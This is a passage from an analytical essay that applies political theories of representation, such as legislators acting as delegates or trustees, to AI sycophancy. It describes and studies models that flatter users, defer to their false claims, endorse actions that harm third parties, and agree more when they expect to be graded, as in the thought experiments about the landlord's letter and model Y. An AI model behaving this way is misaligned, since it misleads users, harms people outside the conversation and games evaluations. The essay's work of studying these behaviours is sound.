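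About four minutes later, respondents read about a congressman who had faced the same kind of conflict when voting on a real energy bill. Doherty randomly varied how the congressman voted. Respondents rated his work and said how likely they would be to vote for him if they lived in his district. Doherty combined these answers into a score out of 100. Siding with the country's wishes over the district's lowered the congressman's score by about nine points, while siding with the country's good over the district's raised it by about nine. Respondents' own politics mattered more, since voting the way they wanted raised his score by about 28 points.

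The congressman scored about ten points lower when he followed his own judgment against public opinion in his district, and eight points lower when he did so against public opinion in the whole country. Nearly all of this loss came from people who disliked his vote. They scored him 18 points lower for defying the district and 14 points lower for defying the country. People who liked his vote neither penalized nor rewarded him for defying the public.

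This partly supports Mansbridge, since people who agreed with the congressman were content to let him think for himself. It also suggests that elections would push a member worried about losing his seat to follow public opinion, because independence lost the congressman support among people who disagreed with him and won him none among people who agreed. Doherty concluded that members who want to be re-elected do best to put their constituents' preferences first. However, he tested one bill, with a short description that left out the congressman's party. Members can also often limit the loss of support by explaining their votes.

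### Legislators who cannot run again

Retirement comes close to isolating the effect of sanctions, because a retiring legislator no longer has to fear defeat but is otherwise largely the same. In *Do Term Limits Limit Representation?*, Wright (2004) reviewed studies of retiring members of Congress and found conflicting results. In one study, members who weren't running again kept the same voting positions but turned up less often. In another, departing members strayed from their constituents, both in general and in the votes on impeaching Bill Clinton.

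Retiring members choose to leave, however. They may be ill, exhausted or disillusioned, and any of these could affect their work whether or not they feared the voters. Term limits avoid much of this problem by making legislators leave. Carey, Niemi and colleagues report in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* that 21 American states adopted limits in the early 1990s and that the first limits began to bar incumbents from re-election in 1996.

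Wright used these limits to test the selection model against the sanctions model. He placed over 8,000 legislators on a scale from liberal to conservative, using more than 41,000 recorded votes from 1999 and 2000, and estimated each district's opinion from its vote in the 2000 presidential election. If fear of defeat made members follow district opinion, those in their final term should have followed it less closely than colleagues who could run again. They did so in only seven of the 22 chambers he could test, and the difference was never statistically significant. This result fits Matsusaka's more recent finding that competitive elections hardly affect how closely legislators follow constituents.

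Wright also found no clear sign that departing members missed more votes or moved closer to their parties' extremes. *Legislative Term Limits and Ideological Representation* cites research finding that term limits reduce effort and increase polarisation, as well as work disputing such claims.

Wright compared different people in the same session, while Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) followed the same people over time in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* They collected about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes for roughly 6,000 legislators in states with term limits. They then compared how each legislator's behaviour changed on reaching the limit with how behaviour changed over the same period among legislators who could still run.

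Legislators who could no longer run sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. The effects were largest among those who never sought office again, which makes sense because a state representative who plans to run for the state senate still has voters to please. Wright may have missed the fall in attendance because a small change in each legislator is hard to detect when legislators differ so much.

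Aidt and Shvets (2011) studied seven states and found that legislators also brought home less state funding for their districts when they couldn't run again. The drop was smaller in states with many districts. One possible reason is that in a state with 100 districts, each district pays only about a hundredth of the cost of its own new bridge, so a legislator who cares about the district has reason to want the bridge even with no election ahead.

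### Do aims and judgment change when the threat goes?

In their book on term limits, Carey, Niemi and Powell reported that limits led legislators to spend less time securing money for their districts and to give the needs of the state and the demands of conscience more priority over district interests. In 2002, the three and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states. They called the main change a "Burkean shift", in which legislators become less beholden to their districts and pay more attention to other concerns.

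This seems to suggest that all three features move together. When the threat disappears, members shift their focus from the district to the whole state and follow their own opinion instead of their constituents'.

But the drop in district funding has at least three possible explanations. Members' aims may have changed. Or they may have always cared about the whole state, but the threat of defeat led them to bring home money they thought the state should spend elsewhere. They would then be Madisonian lawmakers, and removing that threat would have changed their behavior but not their aims. Or they may have worked less, as Fouirnaies and Hall's results suggest.

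The third explanation can even explain some of what legislators said in the surveys. Suppose a member spends 20 hours a week on her district and 20 on statewide matters, and in her last term cuts these to 10 and 15. Statewide matters now take up 60% of her working time instead of half, so she can truthfully say she gives them a higher priority, though she spends five fewer hours a week on them.

Judgment is just as hard to measure. Legislators said that they followed their conscience more, but Wright found no matching change in their votes. He suggested that his broad measure might have missed a few important bills, or that members felt freer without voting differently. The second explanation is plausible if voters had chosen people who agreed with them, because a member who stops asking what her district thinks and votes as she thinks best may then cast the same votes.

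The threat may also have been weak from the start. *State elections, policy choices, and accountability*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, cites evidence from Steven Rogers that voters don't punish state legislators for supporting more extreme positions. Removing a weak threat would change few of the legislators' votes, even if they would have given in to a stronger one. So Wright's result may be better evidence about state elections than about how legislators respond to sanctions.

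Cooper and Richardson's survey of 447 state legislators helps separate the effect of removing the electoral threat from the effect of who enters politics. Across all sitting legislators, they found no significant link between term limits and seeing oneself as a trustee. First-term legislators, however, usually leaned towards the delegate's role, and this tendency almost disappeared among those elected under term limits. Cooper and Richardson thought these newcomers felt freer because they couldn't expect a long career in the chamber.

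If the loss of the threat were the main cause, though, the effect should be strongest among veterans. The limit in these states was eight years, so a newcomer could still face several elections while some veterans faced none. The pattern fits better with two other explanations: term limits attracted people who already wanted to use their own judgment, or newcomers learned a different idea of the job. Carey and colleagues found that limits had almost no effect on the types of people elected, which counts against the first explanation, although the characteristics they measured might not capture a candidate's view of representation.

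Beliefs about democracy may shape whose judgment a legislator follows more than elections do. In *Conceptions of Democracy and Styles of Representation Among Legislators*, Häfner (2025) used surveys of 492 German legislators in 2022 and 361 American state legislators in 2023 that asked how a legislator should vote when his own view, his party's and his voters' conflict. More than half in each country put their own view first. Häfner also scored how populist respondents' beliefs about democracy were, using questions such as whether a democracy should have no elites and whether majority support shows that a decision is correct. The most populist respondents had roughly an 80% chance of putting voters first, and the least populist had a similar chance of putting their own view first.

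Legislators who put voters first because they think democracy requires it would be independent delegates, who don't fit Mansbridge's pairing. But Häfner's evidence is only a correlation, and 5.6% of the American legislators replied. He explains the correlation by people's dislike of holding beliefs that clash, which could produce it in either direction. Someone who has followed the polls for years out of fear may come to believe that following them is right.

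### The New Mexico experiment

Legislators can vote against their constituents' opinion without knowing it. Önnudóttir describes a 1963 model by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes in which following constituents produces good representation only if the legislator perceives their opinions correctly. A researcher who treats every such vote as independence will therefore count some badly informed delegates as trustees.

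For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals ahead of a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

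Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the information caused the change. The effect may also have been larger than first estimated. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, found signs that legislators had shared what they learned, which would have influenced colleagues who received no results. Allowing for this, he estimated a total effect about twice the original estimate.

Yet the experiment can't show why legislators changed their votes. Some may have thought their constituents knew best, while others may have disagreed with the public but feared defeat. Six of Rehfeld's eight types could respond for one or both of these reasons.

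Even the Burkean trustee and the volunteer might respond to residents' opinions. A volunteer who wants to help the district and learns that most residents want a project has evidence about what would make them better off. He can change his mind because of it and still rely on his own judgment, as a doctor does when a patient mentions a new symptom.

Researchers could separate deference from fear by repeating the experiment in a state with term limits. They would give survey results to a random half of the members who could run again and a random half of those who couldn't. If fear explained the whole effect, only members who could run again would respond to the results. If deference explained all of it, both groups would. Fouirnaies and Hall found that members in their last term do less work, so they might also pay less attention to the results. The researchers would need to check that both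 groups had read them.

### Logical, statistical and causal independence

People who say that the three features "vary separately" may mean any of three things. Two features are logically independent if having one doesn't by definition settle whether someone has the other. They are statistically independent if, in a particular population, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are causally independent if changing one wouldn't change the other.

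Kielhorn found it hard to see how a member could feel bound by instructions from a whole nation, but 16% of the members who put the nation first relied on the judgment of their party or its voters. Rehfeld's claim would have stood even if that figure had been zero, because it is about which combinations are logically possible, and one coherent example is enough to show that a combination is.

Statistical independence is a matter of degree and can differ from place to place. Interests and judgment were weakly associated in Kielhorn's eleven countries, but might be strongly associated in a country where regions instruct their members. Mansbridge's proposal depends instead on the relation between judgment and sanction. Mansbridge would predict Wright's finding that votes stay the same when the threat of sanction is removed, but the same would happen in a chamber of dutiful delegates, who would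 keep following their constituents without that threat.

An association between self-reliance and resistance to threats wouldn't show that one causes the other. In the selection model, careful voters produce both, so weakening the threat wouldn't make a member more self-reliant.

A cause can also be present without an association. Suppose that, in a chamber of 100, the threat of defeat makes 20 members vote with their constituents on a bill they would otherwise have opposed. It makes another 20 vote against their constituents because they think voters admire firmness, as Wadsworth believed in 1789. The threat has changed 40 votes, but the number of members who vote with their constituents does not change. An average effect near zero, like the one Wright found, could mean that the threat changed nobody's vote or that it pushed many members in opposite directions.

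## Three questions about AI assistants that "sycophancy" runs together

An AI assistant, like a legislator voting with his district, may agree for many different reasons. Most tests of sycophancy count how often a model agrees with the user, much as congruence scores count matching votes, so very different conduct can get the same score. Rehfeld's distinctions can separate some of these reasons.

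### Trustees and delegates in AI research

Researchers have already applied the terms "delegate" and "trustee" to AI. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI system that stands in for a person should predict what the person would choose or work out what would be best for them. They had a model write biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans, then had four models vote on each one's behalf on policies such as immigration and water fluoridation. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well a yes vote and a no vote would each serve the person in the short and long term, and the researchers combined the estimates.

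Suppose a model gives "yes" 40 points for the short term and 80 for the long term, and gives "no" 60 and 50. With equal weights, "yes" wins by 60 to 55. If the short term gets four-fifths of the weight, "no" wins by 58 to 48.

When the long term counted most, the trustee votes moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. On contested questions, they moved towards the position the model took when it had no voter to represent. For Republican profiles, agreement with that default position rose from 19% in the delegate condition to nearly 62%.

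In Rehfeld's terms, the experiment changed whose judgment guided the vote. It also changed how far ahead the model looked, a factor Rehfeld had set aside. The aim was always to serve one voter, so the "trustee" here is closer to Rehfeld's volunteer than to Burke's trustee. Nobody rewarded or punished a vote.

A difference in aims may still have affected the results. Fulay and colleagues found each model's default position by asking whether a policy would benefit society as a whole, whereas the trustee had to estimate the benefit to one voter. On universal healthcare, the trustee votes of three of the four models matched the default for nearly every profile, rich or poor. The models may have judged that all these people would gain personally, or they may have estimated society's good instead of the voter's. Fulay and colleagues call the drift towards the default a bias, but it could be a bias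 in judgment or a change in whose good the model was estimating.

No published work seems to apply all three of Rehfeld's questions to AI assistants. The mapping below extends his definitions to a case he did not discuss.

### Whose good, whose view and which sanction

An answer can serve the user, the company that supplies the assistant, or everyone it affects. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* discusses a lawsuit that involves all three. The insurer Nippon alleges that ChatGPT validated a woman's reading of a letter and helped her challenge a settlement, leaving Nippon to deal with the resulting court filing. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, designed it to keep users talking so that the company could collect training data. If the first allegation is true, ChatGPT favored the woman to Nippon's detriment. If the second is also true, ChatGPT's agreement with her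 served OpenAI, and she may have gained nothing from it.

We can ask about a model's aims without deciding whether it cares about anyone. We can change who gains and who loses, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.

The judgment could come from the model, the user or the developer's written rules. The model's own view here means the one it gives when nothing indicates what the user thinks. Fulay and colleagues found models' default positions in roughly this way. This view comes from training, and so from other people, but a legislator's opinions also come partly from other people.

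A developer's written rules can guide a model's answers as a minister's policy guides a civil servant. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) collects what OpenAI and Anthropic have written about sycophancy. Since February 2025, OpenAI's rules have required its assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. A model that obeys this rule gets its way of deciding from the developer, but not its opinion on the question.

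Developers can't always choose the source of judgment by stating it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later uses them to write opinions that are supposed to express only the user's views. Yet the opinions that agents wrote unaided resembled one another more (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the closest possible match) than those they wrote after interviewing users about the topic itself (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unaided opinions opened with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because there were only 33 interview-based opinions, but it fits the suspicion of Low and colleagues that a model's defaults come through in place of what it knows about its user. Such an agent would be partly a trustee, even though it was designed as a delegate.

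The question of sanctions is the hardest of the three to apply to AI assistants. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them, and that damage to their reputation may not deter them either. More likely sanctions are a user's displeasure during the conversation, a later rating, and the reward a developer gives in training.

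Reward in training raises a difficulty because it usually comes before the conversation we want to explain. A finished model may keep giving the kind of answer that scored well in training even when nobody is scoring it. Rehfeld's definition concerns the prospect of a reward, so a model that agrees equally often whether or not anyone grades it is only weakly responsive to grading, even if grading made it agreeable. Training in this case is more like Mansbridge's selection than a threat, because the developer picks out a disposition and then lets the model act on it. A model is strongly responsive if its answers change with signs that someone will score them, as a reward-seeking model's would.

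A sanction also differs from a correction. Users of the HABERMOLT site can edit or withdraw anything their agents wrote, and the site emails them each week about something an agent did in their name. This gives users a good deal of control, but an edit only changes the text. It penalises the agent only if somebody uses the edits to train it.

### The landlord's letter

A landlord asks an assistant to improve a letter that raises the rent in his building by a fifth, and asks whether sending it is a good idea. He believes it will be good for both him and the tenants, because he will spend some of the money on repairs. The assistant judges that the letter would be good for him but bad for the tenants, several of whom would have to move, and bad on balance. People who ask such questions give better ratings to assistants that endorse their plans.

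The case has the same structure as the vote on the military base, and the eight types divide in the same way. The table also shows what happens when one feature of each type changes and the other two stay the same. "Others' judgment" here means the landlord's judgment.

| Type | Endorses the letter? | If it used its own judgment | If it weighed the tenants' good too | If nobody rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
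| Burkean trustee | no | no | no | no |
| Civil servant | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Madisonian lawmaker | pulled both ways | pulled both ways | pulled both ways | no |
| Anti-Federalist | yes | pulled both ways | yes | yes |
| Volunteer | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ambassador | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Professional | yes | yes | pulled both ways | yes |
| Pared-down delegate | yes | yes | yes | yes |

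Six types endorse the letter, and all six would give the same answer if nobody rated it.

The civil servant and the Anti-Federalist are sycophantic here. Both are trying to serve everyone, and both judge that the letter fails to do that, but they endorse it only because the landlord believes otherwise. His belief is poor evidence, since he profits from the increase and has told the assistant nothing new about the tenants. If he had said that the tenants had asked for a new boiler and offered to pay for it, the assistant would have had a reason to change its assessment, and agreeing with him would have been ordinary learning.

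The volunteer and the professional would endorse the letter even if the landlord had doubts, because they think it will serve him, and they are probably right. One can still complain that they ignored the tenants, as one might complain about a lobbyist, but a lobbyist who gives his client sound advice isn't flattering him. Calling this sycophancy would lead developers to look for a weakness in the model's judgment when the problem is whose interests it considered.

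I also wouldn't call this one answer sycophantic if it came from the ambassador or the pared-down delegate, though I'm less confident about them. They take the landlord's word for what is good for him, and on that point he and the assistant agree. But taking his word for it is a bad habit. Suppose the increase would empty the building and cost him a year's rent, and he can't see it. The volunteer would warn him, while the ambassador and the delegate would still endorse the letter. An unobjectionable answer can therefore come from a bad disposition, and researchers who want to detect that disposition have to include cases where the user is wrong about his own interests.

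All of this assumes that the assistant endorses the letter only as a good idea for the landlord. If it also says that the tenants will benefit, when it judges that they will suffer, it is misleading him, whichever type of assistant it is.

The clearest sycophant in the table is the Madisonian assistant that gives in, which is not one of the six. It judges the letter harmful on balance and would say so if nobody were rating the answer, but it endorses the letter to get a good rating. This comes closest to the older meaning of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues report that dictionaries describe it as insincere praise of the powerful out of self-interest.

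The answers would change again if the dependent types relied on someone other than the landlord. A civil servant guided by a written rule that assistants must point out serious harm to third parties would not simply endorse the letter. One guided by the tenants' opinion would presumably oppose it, but the tenants aren't in the conversation. Software that collects and summarises many people's opinions could sometimes supply their view. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, warn against letting such summaries settle decisions, because the way people are asked about their preferences helps to shape those preferences.

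### Two models with the same score

Suppose testers give 200 such letters to two models. For half of the letters, the prompt mentions that a grader will score the answer. Model X endorses 60% of letters whether or not the prompt mentions a grader. Model Y endorses 30% when the prompt doesn't mention a grader and 90% when it does.

Model X endorses 60 letters in each half, while Model Y endorses 30 in one half and 90 in the other. Both endorse 120 in total, so a report that gives only one figure will show that each endorses 60% of the letters.

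X and Y tie only because the testers mentioned a grader in half of the letters. If g is the share of letters that mention one, Y's score is 30% plus 60% of g, so Y looks better than X when g is below a half and worse when it is above. If every letter mentioned a grader, Y would score 90%. If only a tenth of real conversations gave any sign of grading, Y would endorse 36% of letters in ordinary use and X would endorse 60%.

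The two models would also need different treatment. Removing every hint of a grader would bring Y down to 30% and leave X unchanged. To find out whether X has a fault at all, the testers would need to know how many letters deserved endorsement, and whether X's answers depended on the letters' merits or the landlords' opinions.

Grading can also make a model less agreeable. A model Z might endorse 90% of ungraded letters and 30% of graded ones because it learned in training that graders penalize flattery. Z scores 60% too. Of the three models, it would seem the most independent in an obvious test and be the most agreeable when a landlord used it at home.

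### When the user asks for disagreement

If the landlord starts by writing, "Be blunt, and tell me if I'm wrong," an assistant that then tells him the letter will hurt his tenants is an instructed trustee. He had the right to instruct it because the advice is for him.

The user asked for the assistant's honest opinion, which might have been favourable. An assistant that found fault with every letter after such a request would still be giving the user what he seems to want, in this case criticism.

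The difficulty arises when he dislikes the answer. In politics, voters mostly make arguments in letters to their member, give orders through meetings, and punish through the ballot. In a conversation with an assistant, all three come as text from the same person, often in the same line. "They told me they'd pay more for a new boiler" is evidence, which the assistant should take into account. "Stop arguing and fix the spelling" is an order about how to help. The assistant can obey it without taking back its opinion, because correcting a letter doesn't mean endorsing it. "You're useless" is a penalty, but it gives no reason to change anything.

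A user who says "I think you're wrong" could be offering evidence, giving an order, or expressing displeasure. Pushback tests usually treat such an objection as pressure alone, which is fair if it contains no new information. But these tests can't distinguish a model that gives in too easily to displeasure from one that misunderstands who decides what and has learned to treat objections as orders.

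The landlord may also ask for bluntness and then give blunt answers low ratings. Voters do much the same when they tell their representative to ignore the next election and then vote her out. If the developer trains the model on those ratings, the model will learn to ignore the landlord's request.

A user's authority over an assistant has limits, as a client's authority over a lawyer does. The landlord can decide that he doesn't want an opinion about his letter, but it is harder to see how he could authorise an assistant to assure him that the tenants will be fine. Perhaps he could agree to be deceived about his own affairs, but this deception would harm the tenants, who haven't been asked. Developers' rules matter here because they can protect people who are not in the conversation and so can't give instructions.

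### What the existing definitions capture

Fulay and colleagues think sycophancy can arise when a model gives too much weight to what users want now, such as affirmation, and too little to their longer-term interests. This explains why flattery can feel helpful and still do harm. It doesn't cover the landlord, whose long-term interests the letter may serve well.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy, published from 2023 to 2026. They classified the behaviour in them by whether a model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly, by agreeing or praising, or implicitly, through tone, framing or omission. They further divided positions into verifiable and subjective ones, and responses to the person into those about traits and those about emotions, which gives eight categories. Coverage was very uneven, with 44 papers on explicit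 agreement with a user's verifiable error and only one on implicit deference to a user's abilities or status.

Separating these questions explains some conflicting results. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on the SycEval benchmark and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT. Both rankings could be right, because SycEval measures whether models give way when users dispute facts, while ELEPHANT measures how they validate users and accept their framing when giving personal advice.

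Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. Over 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they often disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement, while the reliability of the average across all 106 was 0.96. Averaging that many ratings turns even weak agreement into a stable ranking, so the second figure doesn't show that the researchers share a definition. They were most certain about a model that switches from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user objects. They also rated unwarranted praise high, but rated deferential language and a softer tone close to neutral.

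All six endorsements of the rent letter would go in the same part of this taxonomy, under explicit agreement with the user's position. The exact cell would depend on which part of his position is being classified, because whether tenants will have to move can be checked, but whether better plumbing makes up for it is partly a matter of values. The taxonomy records what an answer agrees with and how openly, while Rehfeld's questions are about why the answer came out as it did, so each misses distinctions that the other makes. For example, Rehfeld's table doesn't distinguish agreeing with the landlord about rent from admiring his prose.

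Ye and colleagues set motive aside because most studies can't observe intent. That is a good reason to avoid claims about what a model is trying to do, but a weaker reason to leave out sanctions, because responsiveness in Rehfeld's sense can be measured without knowing intent. Testers only have to compare a model's answers with and without a grader, as in the example of X and Y.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, with three conditions that must all hold. The user must express a belief, a preference or a view of himself, directly or by implication. The model must shift towards it or align with it. And doing so must compromise accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. The paper proposes testing the last condition by asking whether "a knowledgeable, honest, objective advisor" would have said something materially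 different.

One advantage of the definition is that a model can comfort someone, or change its mind when it sees better evidence, without meeting the third condition. Another is that it covers answers that contain no false statements, such as one that builds on a doubtful assumption the model should have questioned. In one of their examples, a user challenges a suggestion from ChatGPT, and it affirms the user's judgment and academic ability when it should have reconsidered the point. They count this as sycophancy because praise replaced assessment.

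The second and third conditions are less clear than they look when applied to the landlord. The volunteer's endorsement aligns with the landlord's view but did not shift towards it, because the volunteer would have said the same to a landlord with no view. All six endorsements meet the second condition if aligning is enough, but only some do if the model must shift.

The third condition depends on whom the objective advisor is advising. An advisor to the landlord might say that the letter is sound and mention that some tenants will leave. An advisor to everyone in the building would tell him not to send it. Both could be knowledgeable, honest and objective. So anyone who applies the test has to assume an answer to the question of aims, and two researchers who apply it to the same endorsement could disagree without noticing that they assumed different clients.

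None of the three conditions involves sanctions. Li and colleagues discuss sanctions as a cause, and recommend giving user satisfaction less weight in training where it conflicts with correction. But X and Y could give identical endorsements of the same graded letter, and the definition would classify the two answers alike.

According to Ye and colleagues, SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots, defines excessive sycophancy by its likelihood to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This definition protects the user from an assistant that manipulates him, but it leaves out the tenants, who may suffer most when his decision is entirely his own.

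### The case for keeping one word

The single word "sycophancy" is still useful. The landlord who sends the letter after an assistant calls it a fine idea probably won't care whether the advice came from deference or a wish for good ratings, and neither will his tenants. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because its answers were "overly flattering or agreeable", it could act on the pattern before anyone had explained it. People who complain about flattery need a word for it, and they can't reasonably be expected to diagnose its cause first.

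The different kinds of sycophancy may also share a cause. Nearly 89% of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause. If they are right, one change to training might reduce several kinds at once, and using separate terms for them could hide this. The evidence for a single cause is mixed, though, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the behaviour was already present before preference-based training began.

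Li and colleagues consider two objections to strict definitions. One is that researchers who fix a definition too early may stop looking for behaviour outside it. The other is that what counts as a problem varies with the setting, so emotional support and medical advice need separate standards. They reply that findings can't accumulate when a term covers many loosely related behaviours, and that separate standards still need a common basis. Their reply is persuasive for research, where people compare numbers from different tests, but less so for ordinary speech.

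These arguments favour keeping "sycophancy" as the name of a family of behaviours, but they give no reason to measure the family with a single score. Doctors still use the word "fever" although they treat malaria and influenza differently, and they don't expect a thermometer to identify the disease. A test that reports how far a model's endorsements change with the user's opinion, with the stakes for third parties and with the presence of a grader would take more prompts than the usual test. But it could show a developer, for example, that its model's endorsements don't change when a grader is present, yet the model accepts whatever landlords say about their tenants.

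## Evidence on whether the three come apart in AI models

To find out whether an assistant defers to users, favours them or responds to graders, researchers would have to change the user's opinion, the stakes for other people and the presence of a grader one at a time. None of the teams below did all of this with the same models, but some did part of it. Others looked inside models for separate mechanisms behind different kinds of sycophancy and found some, but the kinds they distinguished do not match Rehfeld's three questions.

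### Separate mechanisms that follow other lines

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over answers that show some behaviour, then subtract the average over answers that don't. They call the difference a direction. Adding it to the model's numbers while the model writes usually makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting it usually makes the behaviour less common. This is called steering.

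Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for the directions of three behaviours. They used sums and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. Agreeing with a user who says 18 − 12 is 5 counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who says it is 6 counts as genuine agreement. Telling the user he is brilliant counts as sycophantic praise, whatever answer follows.

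In the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed distinct from both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, and changed the rates of the other two behaviours by about one point at most. Steering was less selective in a smaller Llama model, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

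Vennemeyer and colleagues defined genuine and sycophantic agreement by whether the user was right, which is different from Rehfeld's distinction between relying on one's own judgment and relying on someone else's. If the right answer is 6, a model that always took the user's word would say 6 to one user and 5 to another for the same reason, yet the first answer would count as genuine. When the model says 5, we know the user changed its answer, because it had said 6 without the user's input. But when it says 6, its own view matches the user's, so we can't tell which it relied on, just as we can't tell whose judgment a representative followed when a vote happens to match the district's opinion. The directions for the two kinds of agreement may partly reflect whether the claim is true, which a model that knows arithmetic could represent regardless of the answer it gives.

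Praise, such as admiration for the landlord's prose, doesn't belong to any of the three questions.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. In their conversations, a user either makes a false claim, which the assistant corrects, or gives a strong opinion, on which the assistant stays neutral. The user then pushes back with a stock phrase, and the assistant either gives way or doesn't. The researchers trained a simple detector to recognise giving way from the model's internal representations in one kind of conversation, then tested it on the other. A detector score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

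| Model | Detector trained on | Score on false claims | Score on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False claims | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A detector trained on one kind of sycophancy worked almost as well on the other in Gemma, but much worse in Llama. So whether sycophancy is one thing may depend on the model. In Llama, steering with two separate directions reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% at best for one blended direction.

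However, facts and opinions are subjects on which a model might defer. In both kinds of conversation, the user's view replaces the assistant's earlier position, so both concern the source of judgment. The study suggests that a model could rely on users for opinions and on itself for facts, much as Rehfeld allowed a representative to defer on only some matters.

The closest match to Rehfeld's distinctions comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which covers three open models. In each, a small set of components in the early layers carried the user's stated opinion towards the answer, and disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy while leaving factual accuracy largely intact. Pushback without any content worked through a different mechanism. This could reflect the difference between judgment and sanction, because a stated opinion gives the model a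 view to adopt, while a bare objection may signal only displeasure. But a model might also take a bare objection as evidence that it has made a mistake, and the finding doesn't rule that out.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, wrote instructions that gave a Gemma model one of three personalities, each with a different motive for agreeing: a warm one that wants to keep the peace, a flatterer that wants approval, and an anxious one that fears a quarrel. They tested the model with each personality, and with none, in 948 situations where someone pressed it to agree. An AI judge that read the answers classified them correctly only 57.8% of the time, but a detector that read the model's internal numbers identified the personality every time from layer 14 onwards.

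Two of these personalities respond to a sanction: the flatterer wants a reward and the anxious one fears a penalty. Rehfeld would call both induced, so the division falls partly within one of his categories. Jain and colleagues had also told the model which personality to adopt, so their detector may have picked up the assigned role. They repeated the test without personalities, using situations that put each of the three kinds of pressure on the model, and detectors still reached 96.7%. But those detectors might have picked up the kind of pressure in the prompt. To measure responsiveness, the study would have had to examine the model's answers when nobody could approve or disapprove.

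### Deference when the user can't see the answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, came closer to that. They doubted the usual view that models adopt users' false beliefs to win approval. Models have to revise their answers when they receive new information, and they suspected that factual sycophancy is this same process giving too much weight to users' unsupported claims.

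In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic each received multiple-choice questions that they had already answered correctly, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. To make the claim tempting, the wrong answer was the one most plausible to another model. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

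The comparison relevant to sanctions varied who would see the model's answer. In the prompt, Shapira and colleagues told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim moved the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A separate check showed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered.

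This result counts against the Madisonian explanation, at least for these models and questions. A Madisonian assistant knows the right answer but gives in to the user, so it would have gone back to the right answer once the user couldn't see it. The models seem to have been relying on the user's judgment. They might also be sensitive to his displeasure, because a pared-down delegate would adopt his view in both conditions too. The models deferred even without an audience here, but an audience could still matter elsewhere.

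The prompts in both conditions also told the model that its score depended only on correctness. A model that cared about its score therefore had the same reason to be accurate in both, so the experiment isolates the effect of the user's reaction. The experiment could also test whether models respond to scoring by telling some of them that their score depends on the user's satisfaction.

Their other finding suggests that a more self-reliant assistant may also reject reliable corrections. When the user suggested an answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when a trustworthy source suggested the answer, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though on half of the questions the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Switching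 from the user to the better source therefore raised Sonnet 5's adoption rate by 20 percentage points and Opus 5's by only six. Instructions to resist users' suggestions also made models less willing to accept reliable corrections.

A self-reliant model should still respond to evidence. A model can score low on adopting users' claims because it weighs them carefully or because it is stubborn. To distinguish the two, testers have to include cases where the model should change its answer.

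### Approval, the user's good and other people's good

The best evidence on whose interests an assistant serves concerns personal advice, since multiple-choice questions don't measure this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; a later version appeared in *Science*) tested 11 models on questions about how users had treated other people. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases. When given statements that described lying, irresponsibility or harm to someone, the models explicitly endorsed the action in 47% of the responses that took a clear side.

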